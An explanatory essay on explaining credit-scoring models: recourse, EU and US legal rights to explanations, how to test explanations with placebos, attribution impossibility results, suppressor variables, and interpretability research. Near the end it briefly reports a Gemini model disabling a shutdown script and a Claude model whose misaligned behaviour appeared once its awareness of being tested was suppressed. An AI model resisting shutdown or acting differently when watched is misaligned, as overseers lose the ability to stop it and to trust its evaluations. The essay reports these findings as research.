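Recourse is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one by changing things within her control. Researchers often measure how hard this is by the distance between her current position and the nearest point at which the model would approve her.

If the refused applicant cleared all her debts, she would be at 48, so useful advice has to mention a higher income or another postcode. She could also combine changes. With her debts cleared, an income of 3,333 euros a month would be enough, only 333 euros more than she earns now. A list of counterfactuals that change one input at a time wouldn't show her this.

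Advice can be correct but impractical. An extra 1,667 euros a month would mean a pay rise of more than half. Moving house costs money, and rents may be higher where the bank doesn't deduct points. Software that searches for the smallest change to the inputs can't account for this unless someone specifies which inputs people can change, by how much, and how difficult or expensive each change would be. The difficulty and expense also differ between people.

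Even advice she can follow may stop working if the bank retrains its model while she is following it. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, provided nothing else in her finances gets worse. The bank would take on some extra risk, but without the promise she bears all the risk of following the advice.

Recourse can also be harder for one group than another. In the earlier example of two ethnic groups, the average score was 49 in group A and 39 in group B. With the same debt percentage and postcode, someone with group A's average score needs 167 euros more a month to reach the cut-off, while someone with group B's average needs 1,833 euros more. Deck and colleagues point out that the usual measures of fairness between groups miss such differences. They also cite Slack and colleagues' warning that companies can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide the differences.

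### When applicants game the model

An explanation might lead a loan applicant to pay off an existing loan, which improves her score and also makes her more likely to repay the next one. The bank should welcome that change. Banks sometimes refuse to explain their models because applicants might exploit what they learn, but this concern applies only to changes that improve the score without making repayment more likely, such as giving a cousin's address.

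Moving house falls in between. It is honest, and a counterfactual explanation would recommend it, but if postcodes only correlate with repayment, a new address doesn't make her a better borrower. The bank's predictions would then get worse if people followed its advice.

Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations reduce this problem because they direct people towards the causes of the desired result and away from its proxies. But a model's score may not depend on those causes. If a bank's formula ignores savings, an applicant who learns that savings make repayment more likely could save for a year without raising her score. Causal advice is therefore useful to her only if the formula's inputs are themselves causes of repayment. If people can change an input without becoming better borrowers, that may be a reason to change the formula rather than keep it secret.

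### Perceived fairness

Some researchers ask whether explanations make people feel fairly treated, which Deck and colleagues call perceived fairness. Deck and colleagues also mention informational fairness, which means giving people adequate information about a decision and how it was made.

In an early experiment, Dodge, Liao and colleagues showed more than 160 online workers different styles of explanation for predictions of whether defendants would reoffend (*Explaining Models*, 2019). People considered some styles less fair than others, especially comparisons with similar past cases, although the style didn't change how the model worked. Explanations showing whether a different race would have changed the prediction were better at exposing unfair treatment in individual cases. People's earlier opinions about algorithms also influenced their judgements of fairness.

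*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) studied how perceptions of fairness affect people's reliance on an AI's recommendations. Participants inferred people's occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI's recommendation, and saw which words had influenced it. When the highlighted words had to do with gender, participants saw the system as less fair and overrode its recommendations more often. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to follow the recommendations, including wrong ones that matched gender stereotypes. The explanations didn't help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

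Most participants in such experiments have nothing at stake. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people in Austria, including five job-seekers and five employment-service workers. They asked about an algorithm that the public employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The algorithm compared each person with a standard group of young men with secondary education. Being a woman could lower the score, and care duties counted only for women. The agency tested the system in 2018 but put it on hold after legal objections.

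Each participant learned how the algorithm worked from written comments, a conversation with the researcher or an interactive web page, then judged several cases. All could give at least a basic opinion on whether the decisions were fair, but the quality of their reasons varied greatly. People who were given the written comments had the most trouble understanding the system. One of them, a car mechanic who had struggled with the comments, called a classification fair because he had been "of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who had talked with the researcher, argued that the predicted chance was too low and that the employee reviewing it might lack experience.

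Schmude and colleagues studied people's ability to discuss fairness, not whether the algorithm was fair. The study is too small to show that conversation works better than text, and every participant received an explanation, so it can't show how well people would have judged without one. But it suggests that a bank that sends everyone the same letter will leave some applicants unable to assess the decision.

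People tend to see a decision as fairer when it comes with reasons, especially reasons specific to them, whether a human or a machine made it. This makes perceived fairness a poor measure of whether an explanation worked. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that her income was too low. This is true in a sense, since a higher income would have got her the loan, and she may accept it. If the bank instead writes that it deducted 10 points because of where she lives, she may be furious, even though this letter is more informative and the bank treated her the same way in both cases.

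Deck and colleagues quote a finding, reported by Starke and colleagues, that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased. A good explanation should have this effect, so anyone who measures perceived fairness should check whether people rate fair decisions as fairer than unfair ones. A high average rating could just as well mean that the explanations are soothing.

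### Data protection law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22(3) lets her express her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation.

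In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must disclose about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision, and the court hearing her case referred the question to the Court of Justice.

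In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The main purpose of this right is to let them use their rights under Article 22(3), and so to help them contest a decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain terms, so that the person can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

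The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use the term. For the refused applicant, the bank could list the three inputs, the score and the cut-off, and add the two counterfactuals about her postcode and income. If the purpose is to let her contest the decision, the counterfactuals give her grounds to ask why the bank deducts points for postcodes, but they do not tell her the reason.

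Someone with access to the model can easily check compliance. An official can enter the applicant's data with the stated changes and confirm that the result changes as the bank claimed. She should also compare the score in the explanation with the score used for the refusal, which would have revealed the contradiction in CK's case. CK could not do this. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt that recommendation as a general standard.

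Companies often reply that such details are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't decide the outcome in advance by law, so Austria may not apply its rule that normally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. An authority might, for example, examine the bank's whole list of postcodes but tell the applicant only that hers is on it.

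The right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. The Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore apply when a bank's officers merely confirm the score, but it may not apply when they weigh each file themselves. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a 2026 summary by the law firm White & Case, describes them as still under negotiation.

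### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act narrows this gap, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision based on a system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must have one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness. The article excludes critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

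The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank should tell her that the model scored her below the cut-off, that a loan officer reviewed the score and could have overruled it, and that her postcode and income counted most against her. It should also tell her what the officer added, since an explanation of the score alone would be misleading if the officer refused her because of something in the file that the model did not use.

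This mainly helps a person judge and contest a decision, since the article doesn't require advice on how to get a better one. An inspector could check an answer against the bank's records of whether the officer opened the file, how long she spent on it, and how often officers overrule the model. If they never overrule it, the bank should not describe the score as just one consideration.

The duty falls on the deployer, here the bank, which may have bought the model and know little about how it works. The Act separately requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*). Deployers must also tell people when such a system is involved in a decision about them. Otherwise, few would know to ask for an explanation.

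Applicants will have to wait for most of this. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force a few days earlier. According to National Law Review, it moves the date for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main high-risk obligations, so lawyers could argue about whether its date moved too. But the right depends on the system being high-risk under the Act, so a cautious applicant would not count on it before December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions a grace period for existing systems, so a bank that keeps using an old model without significant changes may escape the duty for longer.

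### Credit refusals in the United States

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse-action notice, which either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty covers every refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. American employment law, by contrast, requires a justification only once there is evidence of discrimination. Vredenburgh, who draws this contrast, thinks the difference makes sense because more depends on a single credit decision than on a single job application.

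The notice helps people spot errors and possible discrimination, and gives them some idea of what to improve. "You did not reach the required score" is not an adequate reason. The official commentary on Regulation B allows several methods for choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For the loan formula, this is the same calculation as the feature attribution. She is 8 points below average for her postcode and 3 below for her income, while her debt is better than average, so an accurate notice would list her postcode first and her income second. Another permitted method compares her with people who only just passed, which could change the order.

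The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. She would learn that her income was a problem but not that she needed 1,667 euros more a month, so the notice is a weaker guide to recourse than a counterfactual. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason that it finds embarrassing. Under a duty to provide counterfactuals, the lender might mention only her income.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a 2023 circular it added that ticking the nearest item on the regulator's sample form is not enough if that item isn't the real reason. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on any circular, because it comes from the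 statute and Regulation B.

An examiner can check a lender's notices by taking a sample of refusals, recalculating which factors lowered each applicant's score the most, and comparing them with the reasons given. This takes minutes with the loan formula. If the lender uses a neural network, the examiner also has to decide which attribution method and comparison group to accept, and two defensible choices may produce different principal reasons for the same refusal.

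## Testing whether an explanation achieved its goal

An examiner can confirm that a bank's notice gives the true reasons for a refusal, but this doesn't show that the notice helped anyone. To find that out, someone has to compare people who received the explanation with similar people who didn't, and directly measure whether the explanation achieved its goal.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) criticized researchers for judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

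| Level | In the loan example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Real users on the real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without an explanation | Whether the explanation helps these people with this task |
| People on a simplified task | Volunteers predict whether the formula will approve invented applicants | Whether people can get certain information out of this kind of explanation |
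| Automatic measures, without people | Software counts the terms in an explanation or measures its fidelity | Whether the explanation has a certain formal property |

Tests on the real task give the strongest evidence, but they are expensive and give little evidence about other tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. Simplified tasks suit more general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say which change to the inputs would alter it. Automatic measures are the cheapest, but they make sense only once experiments with people have shown that the property they measure matters.

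Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which cheap measures predict results on real tasks. Later experiments suggest that several popular ones don't.

### Cheap measures that mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a simplified task and a more realistic one with the same material. Participants saw pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either examples of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

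In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the realistic task, 65 people made their own decisions while able to see the AI's recommendation and explanation.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision (simplified task) | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by (simplified task) | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by (realistic task) | 37% | 63% |
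| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong (realistic task) | 63% | 48% |

The examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but measuring how well people could predict the AI did not reveal this benefit. People preferred the lists in the realistic task, and trust was also higher with the lists. A team that chose its explanations by asking users would therefore have picked the type that let more errors through. Overall accuracy was about the same with both types. The sample of 65 people was small, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even the realistic task was an online quiz, so it is weak evidence of how dietitians would behave.

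Automatic measures have done no better. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that faithfulness scores poorly predicted how useful attributions were to people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. Highlighting the important parts of an image helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images. When telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the highlighting did worse than the AI alone.

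### Why a test needs a placebo

Comparing an explanation with no explanation isn't enough, because people respond to the mere presence of a reason. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (2018) cites a psychology experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a justification, even an empty one. Yet most of the XAI studies it reviewed used a group without explanations as their only baseline. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than none.

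A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included one in a large experiment with people and found that real attributions were of marginal use and sometimes led to worse decisions.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models standing in for people as judges of the forecasts. The judges were right 47.9% of the time with a real explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 45.0% with neither, while any text raised their confidence. In a separate test, explanations made the judges less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable because its inputs were abnormal. These results are a reason to run the experiment with people,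 but they can't replace that experiment.

### A complete test for the loan officer

Suppose the bank wants to know whether giving loan officers a list of the facts its model ignores helps them rely on the score appropriately. It needs files where it knows whether the model is right, so it can't use ordinary refusals.

The lender can use loans from before it adopted the model. The testers run the model on the old applications and select 40 that it would have refused. In 20 of them, the borrower defaulted. The other 20 are known errors, in which the borrower repaid and the file contained a relevant fact that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

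The bank then assigns 150 officers at random to three equal groups. They all see the same files and scores and have two minutes per file, but they receive different texts:

- The first group gets no explanation.
- The placebo group gets a true but empty text of the same length as the list, for instance that the system calculated the score from the application and compared it with the cut-off.
- The last group gets the real list.

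To test whether the explanation achieved its goal, the bank counts how many mistaken refusals and how many correct ones officers override. It doesn't ask officers whether they found the text helpful. If officers' individual override rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points with groups of 50 officers.

Afterwards, every officer takes the earlier test of understanding, naming the relevant ignored fact in ten new files. Taking this test first could make officers pay more attention to the explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the realistic task, most preferred the examples, as people had in the simplified task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them.

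A questionnaire can't replace the measure of understanding. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents one that could help the bank choose inputs its officers find clear, but it records only how well people think they understand them.

Finally, the testers check the list against the formula. The results help them find which step between the explanation and the goal failed. In the following invented results, officers without the list can name the ignored fact in 30% of the new files, and all groups override 5% of the correct refusals.

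| List is correct | Officers with the list name the fact | Mistaken refusals overridden: no text / placebo / list | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all files | 85% | 30% / 31% / 65% | The explanation worked |
| In 60% of files | 45% | 30% / 31% / 36% | The information is unfaithful |
| In all files | 35% | 30% / 31% / 33% | Officers did not understand it |
| In all files | 85% | 30% / 31% / 33% | Officers understood it, but it did not help |
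| In all files | 35% | 30% / 50% / 51% | Any text would have had this effect |

Each conclusion calls for a different fix. If the information is unfaithful, the programmers need to correct it. If officers don't understand the list, it needs better wording or they need training. If they understand it but still confirm mistaken refusals, something other than the explanation is the obstacle. If the placebo works as well as the list, the officers probably just needed a reason to pause.

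These conclusions are only likely, because the bank doesn't assign understanding at random. Officers who can name the ignored fact may be more careful, and might have overridden the same refusals anyway. Half of the refusals in the files are also mistaken, which is unusual, so officers may be more suspicious of the score than they would be at work.

One way to get firmer evidence is to deliberately vary a single link. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A highlighted region marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. The researchers shifted this region so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After some practice, participants predicted the AI's decisions with average accuracies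 of 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

Less faithful information therefore did harm, although the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. But many people stayed near 50% even when the highlighting was perfect, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could say what the AI looked for. The explanation failed for them because they did not understand it. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so a questionnaire would have been least informative where the explanations were wrong.

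### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Mathematics can sometimes show, without an experiment, that a type of explanation is unsuited to a goal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about what a model would do if one input changed, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get as the model's only input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, are both complete and linear.

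The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that part of the comparison group lies outside the range the question is about. The type of model must also be flexible enough that its behaviour near the applicant doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, anyone who relies only on the attribution faces the following limit:

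> chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

Each chance is for the least favourable model of its kind. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

In a small example, two models score applicants by income alone. Half of the comparison group earns 2,000 euros a month and the other half earns 4,000.

| Monthly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
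|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 34 | 60 |
| 3,000 euros (the applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 4,000 euros | 60 | 34 |
| Average of the comparison group | 47 | 47 |

Income is the only input, so a complete method must attribute the whole difference between 40 and 47 to it, which gives −7 for both models. But the applicant should earn more under model A and less under model B. Someone who sees only −7 can't tell which model is in use, so whatever raises their chance of giving the right advice for one model lowers it for the other. Adding inputs with separate effects wouldn't help, because a linear method would still attribute −7 to income.

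The attribution can also change when the model's output stays the same for incomes near the applicant's. If model A gave 80 instead of 60 to people who earn 4,000 euros, but stayed the same for incomes up to 3,500, the attribution would change from −7 to −17.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, because a guarantee about the least favourable model may seem too much to ask. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at finding the direction of an effect and at detecting whether an input mattered. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better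 on the tabular data, but not on the images.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the two income models can answer the question with one calculation. For an income of 3,100 euros, model A gives 42 and model B gives 39.4.

Finding out whether an input has any effect within a range takes more runs, because the effect may occur in only part of the range. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying *n* random values and concluding that the input matters if the output ever moves. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of missing a real effect is at most:

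> (1 − 2 × smallest effect that matters / (steepest possible slope × width of the range))ⁿ

With an effect of 0.01, a slope of 1 and a range of 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.6, so five runs reduce the chance of a miss to about 8%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time would take roughly 20,000 runs.

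This works only because the person has specified which input, which range and what size of effect she cares about. An attribution can be produced before anyone has asked a precise question. That is convenient, but it is also why the attribution may not answer her question.

The theorem doesn't apply to the loan formula, whose behaviour is the same everywhere. A debt attribution of +4 for someone 5 points below the average implies a weight of −0.8, so anyone who knows the average can recover the effect exactly. Nor does the theorem concern questions about the comparison group. If a lender reports the factors on which an applicant's points fell furthest below average, as American rules permit, attributions identify those factors directly. The theorem also doesn't show that attributions mislead about any particular network, since training might favour models that behave more simply than the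 theorem allows for. The experiments are evidence against this, but they used small networks.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, retraining a model that relies on one can produce an equally good model that relies on the other. The ranking then has to change to stay faithful, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the order of those two inputs undecided, which makes the ranking incomplete.

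### Important inputs that predict nothing

People can answer questions about a model by running it many times, but they often also want to learn about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that popular explanation methods can't reliably be used for this, because nobody designed these methods to solve a precisely stated problem.

Their main evidence comes from suppressor variables, which are inputs that improve a model's predictions although they have no statistical relationship with the outcome. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to adjust for age.

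In an invented version, healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the disease raises it further. The best model subtracts the healthy value:

> warning score = blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

Suppose the average patient is 60 years old with a blood pressure of 135, which gives a score of 5. An 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 scores 0. Her attributions are +5 for blood pressure and −10 for age, so age looks more important and seems to protect her. But the disease is equally common at every age, and the model uses her age only to interpret her blood pressure.

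A doctor could draw two wrong conclusions from the −10. If she knows that age is unrelated to the disease, she might reject a good model. If she doesn't know this, she might tell older patients that they have less to worry about.

Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give weight to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this mathematically for a case with two inputs. The usual faithfulness tests don't catch the problem, because removing age does make the model worse. Using a readable model doesn't solve it either, because people can misread the visible weight of −0.5 in the same way.

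The problem also affects checks for discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to gender may be using it to cancel out an irrelevant gender difference in another input, which would make its scores depend less on gender overall. An auditor who sees only the weight can't tell whether the model is doing this.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what people need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method. They also want researchers to analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which the right answer is known. One requirement could be that an input gets a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically related to the outcome. A method called Pattern meets this requirement in the two-variable examples by relating the model's output to each input separately. In the blood pressure example, it would give age an attribution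 of zero.

That zero would suit a doctor looking for risk factors but mislead a developer deciding which data the hospital must collect, because the model needs age. Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes call for different definitions of a correct explanation. The attribution of −10 correctly describes the model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the disease. They object that methods rarely come with a statement of which interpretations are valid.

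*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations mainly when they can't fully state what they want from a system, for example because nobody can list every way a self-driving car might fail. If so, demanding a formal problem first could exclude the cases in which explanations are most useful. Similarly, the loan officers' test measures only whether the list helps with errors the bank already knows about. The demand for formal problems therefore seems right for methods used to justify or certify something, but too strict for methods used to look for surprises.

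### Comparison with simple methods

Researchers who study the internals of language models have had a similar debate since 2025. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging this research by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside the research. They ask how precisely a paper specifies the action and how well it has tested the benefit. Their checklist also requires a method to outperform standard alternatives, such as prompting (giving the model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further).

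Sparse autoencoders, a prominent method, have done poorly in that comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many of these features seem to correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers can turn up the feature for baseball and see whether the model starts to write about baseball. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, rates the resulting text for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. On these ratings, simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders, and prompting did best.

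Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the features had poor labels. They labelled features by matching them to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning but still worse than prompting. They also selected features that looked promising for steering and tuned the strength for each one, so the result shows what the best features can do rather than typical ones.

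Prompting is a fair comparison for steering when someone just wants text about baseball, although some researchers suggest it is unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. For someone who wants to know whether a feature means what its label says, the steering result is informative even if a prompt would have worked better.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's internal numbers more accurately, without knowing what a given improvement was good for. The team learned far more from tasks with a clear outcome, and it now recommends choosing such a task early and trying the simplest methods first.

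In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

Internal methods were also useful in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested by subtracting a single direction from its internal numbers, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

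Judging research by tasks has its own risks. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a method can reveal something true about a model without beating a simple alternative. Critics who commented on the DeepMind post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so, and advises those who do to check regularly whether their findings are useful.

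The bank's position is simpler because it wants to make better decisions, not to understand loan formulas in general. It should add a fourth group to its test, whose officers see only the score and one fixed question: "Does the file contain anything important that the score leaves out?" If they catch as many mistaken refusals as the officers with the list, the bank doesn't need to build the list.
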